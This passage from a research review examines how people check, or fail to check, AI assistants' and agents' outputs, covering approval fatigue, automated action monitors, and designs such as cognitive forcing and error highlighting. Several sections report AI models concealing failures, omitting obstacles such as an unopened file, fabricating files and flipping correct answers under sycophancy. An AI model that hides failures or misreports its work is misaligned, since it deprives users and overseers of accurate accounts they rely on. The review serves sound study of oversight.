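| Bastani and colleagues | Grades 17% lower after GPT Base | GPT Base was wrong about half the time |

The finding that people can learn from an assistant without falling behind therefore comes mainly from studies of assistants that gave little false information. Assistants in everyday use are wrong more often, at least on difficult questions.

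The maths experiment is the exception. PsyPost reports that GPT Base gave the right answer only 51% of the time and that students copied its flawed answers. According to *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a summary of the research, Bastani and colleagues considered whether GPT Base's errors might mislead students when they later worked alone, or whether it might become a crutch that kept them from practising. They concluded that students had used it as a crutch. But a student who copies a wrong method can be both misled and deprived of practice. Students with GPT Base felt they had learned as much as everyone else, so they didn't notice the harm, whatever its cause.

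Other evidence suggests that people who know less are easier to mislead. The unsure students in the persuasion experiments and the programmers without security training in Perry and colleagues' study fit this pattern. In Wu and colleagues' puzzles, the weaker half of participants asked for the three-position hints on 37% of puzzles, compared with 22% for the stronger half. Afterwards, the weaker half were more likely to believe they had found a good strategy, although they performed worse.

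Expertise only partly protects users from AI errors. Yao's review describes a study in which both novice physicians and experienced radiologists made more wrong diagnoses when AI gave them wrong advice than when they had no advice. It also describes a three-month experiment with patent lawyers. When they later worked without AI, the senior lawyers who had used it did better than colleagues who hadn't, but the junior lawyers showed no average gain. Compared with the comparison group, more of the juniors who had used AI did well and more did badly, so it seems to have helped some of them learn and kept others from learning.

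Another reason to be careful about learning a subject from the same assistant one will later have to check is that the learner may absorb its errors. Suppose somebody learns 100 tax rules from an assistant that is consistently wrong about three of them. They can now spot a careless slip on the other 97, but the assistant's mistakes on those three will look right to them, and those are the mistakes it is most likely to make again. Kelly and colleagues found that the strongest models make few careless slips and tend to repeat the errors they do make, so what people learn from a model may be least useful for catching the errors that remain. A textbook may contain errors too, but they are unlikely to be the same ones.

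Users who do some of the work themselves can discover that an explanation is false. The seven programmers in Shen and Tamkin's conceptual inquiry group asked the assistant about Trio and then ran code they had written themselves. A wrong explanation could well have made the program fail or print something strange. Someone who only read the explanation would not have had that warning.

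## When can a user safely give an instruction and accept the result?

Checking takes time, and many results aren't worth checking. Someone who has an assistant alphabetize a guest list gains nothing by asking how it did so. Questioning doesn't always improve results either. Recchia and colleagues' participants would have scored slightly higher by accepting GPT-3.5's direct answers than they did by cross-examining it. On tasks that suited GPT-4, the consultants in Dell'Acqua and colleagues' experiment were faster and produced better work when they used it. Accepting the result is therefore a sensible default, as long as users can tell which results need a check.

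### Checking as a cost-benefit choice

A check is worth making if, on average, it prevents more loss than it costs:

e × d × L > c

As in the formula for uncaught errors, e is the model's error rate and d is the chance that a check exposes an error. L is the loss from an uncaught error minus the cost of fixing a caught one, and c is the cost of the check.

Suppose a cook asks an assistant to scale a recipe from four people to six, and the assistant has a 2% chance of making a mistake that would spoil $20 worth of food. Recalculating every quantity would expose 90% of mistakes. It takes two minutes, which costs $0.50 if the cook values their time at $15 an hour. This check prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.9 × $20 = $0.36, so it isn't worth the $0.50. But a ten-second look for absurd quantities costs only about $0.04, and it would prevent an average loss of $0.20 even if it exposed just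 half of the mistakes.

Now suppose a company that may want to leave its office asks for a summary of the lease. There is again a 2% chance of a mistake, this time that the summary omits or misstates the notice period. Missing the deadline would cost another year's rent, or $30,000. Reading the lease would take an employee an hour, at a cost of $60, and would catch 80% of such mistakes. It would prevent an average loss of 0.02 × 0.8 × $30,000 = $480, eight times its cost. Skipping the check would make sense only if the error rate were below 0.25%, or one summary in 400.

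Checking is worthwhile less often with better models. GPT-6.2 Astra got about one in 45 of Kelly and colleagues' questions wrong. At that rate, a one-minute check that always worked would save time on average only if an error would otherwise waste more than 45 minutes. For Claude Haiku 5.5, which got about one in six wrong, the threshold would be six minutes. But people may give better models bigger jobs, which raises the loss from each error.

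The inequality leaves out the harm that some checks do. Asking a sycophantic model "are you sure?" about the lease takes seconds, but may turn a right answer into a wrong one. The inequality also leaves out learning, which may give a trainee bookkeeper good reason to work through a calculation even if the assistant got it right.

### Which outputs are cheap to check?

An output is easy to check when the user can confirm it with little effort and without the assistant. Checking is sometimes much easier than doing the work. For example, writing a sorting program takes skill, but anyone can see whether the list it produces is in order.

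| Output | Quick check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Total of forty invoices | Add them up in a spreadsheet | An invoice that nobody supplied |
| Function that converts dates | Run it on ten rows with known answers | A date format that none of the ten rows uses |
| Translation into the user's own language | Read it for sense, and compare it with the original if possible | A fluent mistranslation, if the user can't read the original |
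| Citation | Open the source | Other sources that disagree |
| Summary of an unread document | Search the document for key terms | Anything the user didn't think to search for |
| List of a plan's risks | Compare it with a list made beforehand | Risks that appear on neither list |

People ask for summaries to avoid reading the document, but checking a summary thoroughly requires reading it. A user can ask for a page number beside each claim, which makes false statements easy to find but doesn't reveal what the summary leaves out. When the stakes are high, as with the lease, delegating the summary may save little time.

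Users can run a test on only a minority of what they ask Claude for. In its June report, Anthropic sorted the main output of each conversation in its chat products into more than 30 types. Code and technical work made up about a sixth of conversations. Conversational outputs, such as explanations and advice, made up about a third, and written work, such as reports and presentations, made up about another third.

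Anthropic also had a model rate, from 1 to 5, how much Claude decided for itself in each conversation. Calculations, translations and short answers to questions scored lowest, while apps, websites, games and presentations scored highest. People therefore tend to leave Claude the most discretion over outputs that have many acceptable versions. A user can easily see whether a website loads, but has no single right answer to compare it with.

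### Do people check when it pays?

In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether people weigh the effort of checking an AI's advice against the benefit. In five experiments, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made the advice on a difficult maze easier to check, but helped less when the explanations were hard to follow. People also overrelied less when a right answer earned them more money.

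The researchers concluded that people decide whether to engage with an AI's answer by weighing the effort against the benefit. Mazes suit this idea well because anyone can check the proposed route by tracing it.

Newer results are mostly consistent with this. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected about twice as many of the chatbot's wrong answers when the researchers paid them for accuracy and told them how they had done. The 12 regular AI users interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) said they checked less when the stakes were low, they were short of time, or the AI had done well before. One said they would not use an output directly for a high-priority task.

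Users of Claude Code also seem to save their attention for bigger decisions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), they reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests for permission to take an action, such as running a command. Most of those commands are probably harmless, and people may reject a plan simply because they want something else. Still, a plan covers a whole job and a permission request only one of its dozens or hundreds of steps.

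People can weigh costs sensibly and still make bad choices if they misjudge how often the model is wrong.

### How people revise their trust

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested how well people learn an AI's error rate from experience. In the study, 240 US adults did three tasks in random order, with ten questions each. The AI's answers were scripted to be right on 30% of grammar questions (worse than guessing between the two options), 60% of travel-planning questions and 90% of picture questions. For each question, participants chose to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

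The researchers compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. In their version, a person starts out as if they had already seen n answers. Each real answer then moves their estimate by

(outcome − current estimate) / (n + t)

where the outcome is 100 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and t is the number of real answers seen so far, including this one. Take someone who thinks the AI is right 70% of the time and holds that view as firmly as if they had seen nine answers. If the AI gets the first question wrong, their estimate should move by (0 − 70) / (9 + 1) = −7 points, to 63%.

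Participants changed their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far, which would leave them at about 66% or 67% in this example. The researchers worked out n from participants' own predictions of how one right or wrong answer would change their minds, so participants fell short of their own standard. Some of the shortfall may be an artefact, because people find such hypothetical questions hard to answer precisely, and random error in their predictions could make the measured rate of updating look too low. The strictest analysis used fewer than half of the 7,200 trials.

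Beliefs about the AI also carried over between tasks. For every 10 points higher that someone rated the AI at the end of one task, they rated it about 3 points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues treat carrying nothing over as the rational choice. That seems too strict for real assistants, since a model that writes good code is probably better than average at maths too. But the carry-over can mislead someone who has watched an assistant fix fifty commas and then asks it to plan a trip.

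People's confidence in the AI and in themselves affected whether they delegated. With self-confidence held constant, rating the AI 30 points higher multiplied the odds of delegating by about 1.8. Being 30 points more confident in oneself cut those odds by a little over a third. People who were generally inclined to trust automation also rated the AI higher before seeing any answers.

Participants in this experiment learned about every mistake, but ordinary users don't. If a model is wrong 10% of the time and its user notices a quarter of the errors, it will appear to be wrong 2.5% of the time. A user following the cost-benefit rule will then skip many checks that were worth making, and so have even fewer chances to discover the true error rate.

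### Why agents make checking harder

With agents, people normally give an instruction and wait for the result. A typical article took one prompt in Claude Code but 13 rounds in chat. Part of the difference is that people use Claude Code for different jobs, but Anthropic attributes about two thirds of the gap in Claude's autonomy between Claude Code and chat to people handing over more of the same tasks. The gap remained when Anthropic compared conversations with the same model.

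Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* examined millions of interactions with agents. Blockchain News reports that new Claude Code users let the agent run without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions, while people who had completed about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

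This suggests that people move from approving every step to stepping in when something looks wrong. That could be a good use of their attention, but experienced users may also give Claude longer or harder jobs that need more correction. The figures also don't show how many interruptions stopped a real mistake, or how many mistakes occurred without an interruption.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that today's agents make people worse at overseeing them. An agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them. Its user has to follow all this while pursuing their own goal, and after many routine approvals they stop paying close attention. Because they do less of the work, they also lose the skills and situational awareness they would need to step in. This extends the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that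 industrial automation left operators least prepared for the rare moments when they had to take over.

Mitchell and colleagues also speculate that if developers train agents on users' approval, tired users will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, and agents will produce more of them. They do not claim to have observed this feedback loop.

They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as it goes, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The tools do differ in this way, but much of their evidence that people's abilities decline comes from older kinds of automation, short experiments and users' own accounts. The evidence that people approve actions too readily is stronger.

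### Approving each step

Anthropic tested approvals with 1,053 paid testers, who used Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers changed the text of one permission request to show a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. They rejected about 17% of these commands when they appeared early in a session and about 5% when they appeared after 50 or more other requests. An automated check that uses a model to review each action blocked 89% of the same commands.

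Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default for many customers. The testers also risked little, since they weren't working on their own projects. Approving a command without reading it is less risky in a test environment than on a computer that holds a company's only customer database. However, knowing that somebody was evaluating them should have made the testers more careful, though they didn't know what the evaluation was for.

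The 89% catch rate is also hard to interpret without a false alarm rate. At Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, about 10% of sessions included at least one blocked action, but that figure doesn't separate dangerous actions from harmless ones. The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to dismiss, and it fits the idea that repeated approval becomes a habit.

An agent can produce a wrong result, such as a faulty invoice total, without running a dangerous command or taking any other action that anyone would want to block.

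### Checking the finished work

After their interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues studied this problem in an experiment with 36 people who knew Python. Each participant used a coding agent to write six short functions. Two of the agent's solutions were correct, two failed a built-in test, and two passed the test but contained a hidden defect. The researchers had told participants that the test covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee correct code.

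Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with usable results, or 39%. The table shows how far they got.

| Stage | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

They fixed the other two defects by different routes, such as reading and editing the code.

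One task was to calculate what a customer owed, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't reveal this, but testing a $50 charge followed by a $50 refund would, because the balance should be zero. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in this task but 8% in the hardest task, so the overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

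In terms of the earlier formula, participants checked in 92% of cases (v), but only 43% of those checks led to a fix (d). Better checks would have helped far more than more frequent ones, since checking every case with the same skill would have raised the share of defects fixed only from 39% to 43%.

How much a passing test should reassure a user depends on how likely the test is to expose mistakes. If 20% of an agent's functions contain a defect and the tests expose 90% of defects, a function that passes has about a 2% chance of being faulty. If the tests expose only 10% of defects, that chance is 18%, barely below the original 20%.

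Asking the agent for help often didn't solve this. Some participants told it to "check" the code without saying what to look for, and others had it write tests, which they then ran. A test written by the agent can be good, but the user has to know what it covers. One participant noticed that the supplied example didn't test whether the code ignored capital letters, tested that, and found that the code failed.

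People rarely seemed to know when they had missed something. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 after 79% of the tasks in which they left a hidden defect in place. They spent longer on tasks where they fixed the defect (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8), but some of that time must have gone into the repair.

Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. But experience with agents was not clearly linked to how many defects people fixed. This result doesn't support the weak version of the hypothesis, although with only 36 people the researchers could have detected only a fairly strong link. It also shows neither the adaptation that critics of Mitchell and colleagues expect nor the decline that Mitchell and colleagues fear.

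Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed. They fixed 28% of hidden defects before this and 51% after. They checked about as often as before and their average confidence hardly changed, but they tended to choose more relevant checks and were better at recognising defects. Practice may explain part of the improvement, and one participant said the results had made them suspect a trap.

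A visible failure may also make people more alert, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the hidden defect. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues call this result suggestive.

### Obstacles that the agent doesn't mention

Omissions are harder to catch than wrong statements because they give the user nothing to inspect. Suppose an agent has to total a company's spending from twelve monthly bank statements, and the file for November won't open. If the agent adds up the other eleven and reports the total without mentioning November, every figure in its report is correct, and repeating the addition will confirm the total. The user will discover the problem only by counting the months or having some idea of what the total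 should be.

Current models sometimes fail to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that the company's new models did this more often than GPT-6 Astra in two tests. In most of OpenAI's other alignment tests, the new models scored about the same as the older one.

Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, cites a report in The New Stack that GPT-6.2 Astra is "twice as likely to hide coding failures". It is hard to decide how much to check from this figure without the underlying rates. Under the cost-benefit rule, a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% would matter only for jobs where a hidden failure would do serious harm, while a rise from 10% to 20% would justify checking almost everything.

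Omissions also make checking harder. A user can look up a doubtful figure, but finding something missing requires working out what ought to be there, which can take as long as doing the job. The easiest defence is to decide beforehand what a complete result would contain, such as twelve months, forty invoices or a termination fee.

Questioning is more likely to reveal the problem here than it is with an invented court case, because the agent tried to open the November file and its record of the session contains information that the user lacks. The user can usefully ask, "Which files couldn't you open?" But the answer comes from the same model that left the problem out of its report, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures, substituted other sources for unavailable ones and fabricated files. They suggest comparing an agent's summary with the log of its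 actions, which is a more independent check.

Users can also ask for this information in the original instruction. OpenAI found that instructions it added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. Someone who writes "list every file you couldn't read, and stop if any month is missing" is still using the agent directively, but makes an omission less likely.

### Can tests and spot checks replace questioning?

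In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the hidden defects passed a test, and most of the people who checked further still missed them. This weakens the argument that users don't need to question an agent step by step if they test the result. The approval data partly support that argument, since people who review dozens of small steps seem to catch few of the dangerous ones.

Spot checks can miss errors. Suppose an agent sorts 200 invoices into spending categories, and the user checks 20 at random. If ten of the 200 are in the wrong category, the user has about a 66% chance of finding at least one. If only one is, the chance is 10%. Even if all 20 are correct, as many as 26 of the 200 could plausibly be wrong. Random checks can reveal that an agent is doing a job badly, but they often miss a single expensive mistake. Checking the 20 largest invoices would usually protect more money.

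Mitchell and colleagues recommend some of the same shortcuts. They suggest having software check whatever doesn't require judgement and letting people review related changes together instead of one at a time. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to test whether reviewers are still paying attention. They list many more remedies, some of which depend on how developers design the assistant.

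Tests at the end also come too late if the agent has already done something irreversible, such as emailing the wrong customers or deleting the only copy of a file. Irreversible steps justify an interruption even if most routine ones don't. Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on. The user can often arrange the work so that few steps are irreversible. For example, a company could have an agent clean up a copy of its customer records. The company could then compare the number of customers and the total amount owed in the copy with those in the original, and read the records that changed most, before approving the command that replaces the original.

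## Can the design of an assistant make users catch more errors?

Some designs help people catch more of an assistant's errors, but in the experiments so far people still missed many. The more successful designs either made people think before they saw an answer or pointed them to the passages that needed checking. Both approaches could help directive users in particular, because neither relies on the user deciding to ask a question.

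### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means designing an interface to make users think before they can accept an AI output. It comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" prompt doctors to question their first impressions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested it on 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI correctly identified that ingredient 75% of the time.

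Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to click a button to see them, choose their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds. The table shows how well participants picked the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
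| Right on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but recovered less than half of the accuracy people lost by seeing its suggestions. The three designs didn't differ significantly from each other.

Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, accuracy on the questions it got right must have fallen from about 72% to 67%. Some of the improvement on wrong suggestions therefore probably came from people doubting the AI more in general. But accuracy fell much less on correct suggestions than it rose on wrong ones, so people also seem to have become better at telling which suggestions were wrong.

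Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also trusted and liked them slightly less, but these differences could be due to chance. Across all the designs with AI, people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. So a company that keeps the version its users rate highest could end up with the one that helps them least.

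Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't, but this depends on the measure. When participants had to choose both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement, accuracy on wrong suggestions rose from 2% to 11% for the first group and from 3% to 6% for the second. For the ingredient to remove alone, the two groups gained about the same (8% to 29% and 9% to 26%).

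Forcing designs don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and none of the three forcing designs tested reduced the bias caused by AI recommendations.

### Questions about the AI's plan

Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing on longer outputs in their writing experiment, where three of five AI plans and drafts contained a planted error. After reading each plan and draft, three groups of participants had to answer questions about the plan before giving feedback. The first group chose a step and identified what the AI must have assumed. The second picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. The third did both exercises. A fourth group only clicked "Proceed".

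People who looked for assumptions had the highest catch rate and those who answered the "what if" questions had the lowest, the only significant difference in catch rates between any two groups. The test appears to have treated each person's three judgements of faulty drafts as independent, which would make the result look more certain than it is. People who only clicked "Proceed" had the highest false alarm rate and those who looked for assumptions had the lowest, but none of the differences in false alarms was significant.

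Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions exercise reduced overreliance most effectively. However, it did not reliably do better than no exercise, the comparison that would matter most to a designer.

In a second analysis, which adjusted for the task and participants' traits, the assumptions group had less than half the "Proceed" group's odds of giving accurate feedback. But this analysis also shows people doing better on faulty drafts than on clean ones, the reverse of the raw results. The researchers may have coded accuracy backwards in this analysis, in which case the assumptions exercise did help. Until someone resolves the conflict, the experiment is weak evidence either way.

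Participants rated doing both exercises as more helpful than doing either alone, even though doing both didn't reliably improve their feedback.

### Showing answers or sharing out the work

Another approach is to change how much of the model's answer people see. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026) compared two versions of this on 122 questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence. In one, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. In the other, the model split the question into subtasks and passed the ones it was unsure about to a person.

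Showing people two answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. Most of the gain came on the 46 questions the model got right, where accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points, or about eight more right answers. On the 76 questions it got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, or about four more right answers, which could be due to chance. People tended to favour the model's first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

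The subtasks did not produce the same imbalance. Xu and colleagues attribute this to people answering subtasks without seeing the model's answers. This is less clear from their description of the method, in which participants see the list of subtasks with the model's proposed answers. Participants may still not have seen a proposed answer to the whole question, which could explain the result.

Subtasks raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts, but not on questions about whether an AI was being deceptive. People received only 0.5% of the subtasks for the long texts, so the model must have done nearly all the work. For the deception questions, the model created subtasks about the conversation's topic, such as gardening, but none about the AI's suspicious behaviour. Each result is probably based on no more than about 20 questions.

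Subtasks had no such advantage in Shi and colleagues' larger study, where the model had often filled them in already. Splitting up a task probably helps people catch errors only if they do some of the important parts themselves.

### Highlighting what to review

*Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a test of a lighter kind of friction. Researchers from MIT and the consulting firm Accenture gave Accenture's business research staff 70 hours to write two company summaries using text from ChatGPT. One group received plain text. A second saw possible errors in orange and a list in blue of information that was in the prompt but missing from the output. A third saw all of this plus purple highlights on text that was probably correct.

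People with plain text missed 31% more errors in the first summary and 10% more in the second. The difference was larger for omissions. People with plain text noticed 17% of them, compared with 54% for people who saw only errors and omissions marked and 48% for people who saw all three colours. The third colour added 43% to the time people took on the first summary and 61% on the second. Marking only errors and omissions had no significant effect on time.

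The result for omissions is the most useful, because omissions are hard to spot by reading. Software can find some of them by comparing the output with what the user supplied, without having to verify any facts.

But people helped produce the highlights for this experiment. A real tool would miss some errors and mark some correct passages, and users might come to treat unmarked text as safe. The researchers left some errors unmarked to test attention, but the article doesn't report separately how many of those errors participants found, or give a false alarm rate.

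Highlighting didn't make people think they were any better at spotting errors. In Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, the MIT researcher Renée Gosline interprets this as a sign that people overestimate their ability to detect errors. But they may have been right that the tool had taught them little, since it pointed out the errors for them.

### Showing uncertainty

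An assistant could also warn users when it is unsure. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarizes earlier research showing that people are less likely to accept wrong answers that come with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...", although the effect depends on the wording. Showing confidence as a number may help less. In one version of the meal experiment, people saw the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever it was uncertain, and they did not do significantly better than with the explanation alone.

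Warnings based on a model's confidence can direct people to errors only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. In the study by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones on the deception questions, so such a warning would not have helped users find errors there.

Suppose a model is wrong 5% of the time, and hedges on 39% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. About one hedged answer in six would be wrong, compared with one in 29 of the others. Someone who checked only the hedged answers would have to check just 11% of all answers, but would still miss at least 61% of the errors. (The 39% is how often Anthropic's models hedged on the questions they failed in Kelly and colleagues' benchmark. The other figures are invented.)

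Links to sources may help users catch errors more than explanations do. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* describes research in which explanations made people trust both right and wrong suggestions more, while sources made them more likely to accept right ones and less likely to accept wrong ones. Sources also let users check a suggestion against something other than the assistant.

### Assistants that ask the questions

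An assistant could help users catch errors by asking them questions. In 2023, Danry and colleagues found that people became better at spotting flawed reasoning when an AI phrased its explanations as questions, according to *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026). This is promising for arguments, where the flaw is visible in the text, but a question can't reveal that a date or a court case is invented unless it prompts the user to look it up.

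Eleftheriou and colleagues compared an ordinary chatbot with one that gave hints, one that contrasted different approaches, and one that had students work with explanations from a "future self". Among 85 participants, those who used the ordinary chatbot learned least but felt that they understood a lot. Those who got hints learned most. The "future self" version took more effort, but its users judged most accurately how much they understood. That could help people decide when to check the chatbot's answers, but the researchers didn't measure how many of its errors people caught.

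The main assistants have study modes based on similar ideas. In 2025, Anthropic introduced a learning mode for Claude, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT, and Google added Guided Learning to Gemini. These modes typically break a problem into steps, ask what the user thinks, and offer hints before a full answer. They don't make the model's facts more reliable, so the hints can still be wrong. Users also have to turn them on, which someone who just wants a finished spreadsheet is unlikely to do.

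A limited search found no trial that measured whether people catch more errors in these modes. Trials of similar tools, like those of the hint-giving maths tutor, are about learning. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports on a trial of LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, in five UK secondary schools. Human tutors supervised its sessions, so students had less need to catch its mistakes.

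*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes another trial, which assigned learning-oriented use more directly. Researchers randomly split 572 students at the University of Nottingham into three groups, which studied Esperanto with web browsing only, with ChatGPT, or with ChatGPT and written advice on using it to learn. Adding a few wrong answers to a trial like this would show whether the advice also helps people catch errors.

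### Does AI literacy training help?

Training could change how people use any assistant, but the evidence that it reduces overreliance is mixed. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied a two-hour workshop for 13- to 15-year-olds at a French school. Students learned how language models work and fail, and practised judging and improving the models' answers. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot, using suggested prompts that sometimes left out important information.

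When trained students accepted one of these poor prompts, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for untrained students. They also accepted fewer poor prompts (52% compared with 67%) and got slightly better final scores. Their judgements of whether the chatbot's answers were correct depended more on the quality of the prompt, which suggests they were better at telling good answers from bad ones.

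This is some of the best evidence that people can learn to question an assistant. But Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable, so the groups may have differed beforehand. They also excluded 27 students who attended the workshop but missed the test. A generic answer to a vague prompt is easier to recognise as inadequate than a specific answer that is false, and the study did not cover checking facts against outside sources.

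In a more direct test in 2025, Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru gave some high-school students a text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails, then had all the students solve maths puzzles using ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. The text did not significantly reduce how often students accepted wrong suggestions, and it made them reject more correct ones.

Simple warnings may have a similar problem. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans talk to a model that was trying to change their political views. People's views changed about half as much when they were given a short warning that models can be told to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning did not significantly lower their trust in AI in general. It made people harder to persuade, but it may not have helped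 them tell true claims from false ones.

Practice with wrong answers might help users catch more errors than warnings do. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a classroom tool that students use to test chatbots they have designed. The tool deliberately gives plausible wrong answers, but only when a student's instructions to the chatbot are unclear, incoherent or too vague. Students may notice more errors this way, but they could also wrongly conclude that clear instructions guarantee a correct answer.

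### What developers tell their models to do

Developers have published guidelines that affect how much an assistant encourages users to think for themselves. Anthropic uses Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues' *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) in training Claude. Its test for dependence is whether the person, on reflection, would approve of relying on Claude. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, in which case Claude can simply provide it. If the person has said they want to improve their skills, Claude should take that into account.

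Askell and colleagues also want Claude to acknowledge uncertainty and express exactly as much confidence as it has. But they consider excessive caution a real drawback and discourage needless caveats and lectures. They acknowledge that Claude may not always behave as they intend.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. OpenAI explains in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that users and developers can override most of the spec's guidelines. These defaults include expressing uncertainty, stating assumptions and avoiding sycophancy, according to a list of the spec's headings in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the newsletter thezvi. Users who ask for short answers without caveats may therefore lose some warnings about what to check. OpenAI's later additions on dependence mostly concern emotional reliance on the assistant, which is a separate problem from accepting its errors, such as a wrong invoice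 total.

Both companies therefore leave directive users largely free to take an answer without engaging further. They rely more on the model, which is supposed to signal when its answer may be wrong. This works only as well as the model can detect its own errors, and that ability is limited.

### Is friction protective or paternalistic?

People who favour friction point out that users can't know which answers need checking, and that those who trust the assistant most are the least likely to check. An interface that makes everyone pause would reach those users, but optional checks may not. In the Penn State experiment on false health claims, trust fell only among people who clicked the button to verify.

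The argument against friction is that most answers are right, and adults are entitled to decide how much effort a task deserves. The meal experiment gives a rough idea of how much time friction takes. A 30-second wait on each of 100 answers adds up to 50 minutes. If forcing helps people get 19 more answers right out of every 100 that the AI gets wrong, they wait about ten minutes per error avoided when the AI is wrong 25% of the time, and more than two hours when it is wrong 2% of the time.

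People also find ways around friction. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 people do short writing tasks with six deliberately awkward chatbots. One required prompts of at least 20 words, another replied only with questions, and a third blurred its answer unless the user held down four keys at once. While developing the first chatbot, Chen and Gero found that people could easily get around a minimum length, so they blocked prompts that kept repeating the same sentence.

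All six designs made the tasks slower and harder, but people also felt more ownership of what they wrote. The designs helped when they made people work on the writing itself, and got in the way when the effort went into using the interface. Chen and Gero did not test whether anyone caught more errors. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) argues for less disruptive methods, because people who write with AI need to keep their flow, and tests telling people what values an AI may have. But relying on AI less is an improvement only if people reject bad suggestions more than good ones.

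Nobody has shown that the benefits of friction last. The meal experiment took about 15 minutes and the writing experiment about an hour. Claude Code's testers rejected fewer dangerous commands after approving dozens of others, which suggests people may soon click through any step that appears every time. Friction that appears only before a payment or an irreversible change would interrupt users less often, and they might keep noticing it for longer.

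Incentives are another option, since even the small payments in Marcoccia et al. made people more accurate. Most employers couldn't pay for each right answer, but they could reward people for finding errors.

Colleagues may matter as well. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated 400 people who repeatedly chose to solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer or verify it. Accepting an answer became more attractive when more of a person's contacts had accepted one unchecked in the previous round:

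value of accepting = trust in the AI − cost of using it + s × share of contacts who didn't check

In a simulated scenario with hard tasks and a poor AI, raising the strength of social influence from 0 to 0.6 reduced how often simulated users chose to verify from 29% to 0.2% of the time. With social influence at 0.3, they did so about 4% of the time. Making checks easier raised that to only 12%, while letting users see their contacts' checks raised it to nearly 100%.

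This result comes from a model that assumes people copy those who don't check, so it isn't evidence that they do so in real workplaces. The comparison between remedies is also uneven, because Biswas gave visible checking a social influence of 1.0 and visible unchecked use only 0.3. With weaker influence, checking recovered only partly. An employer could test the idea by showing some teams which documents their colleagues had checked, planting a few errors, and counting how many each team found.
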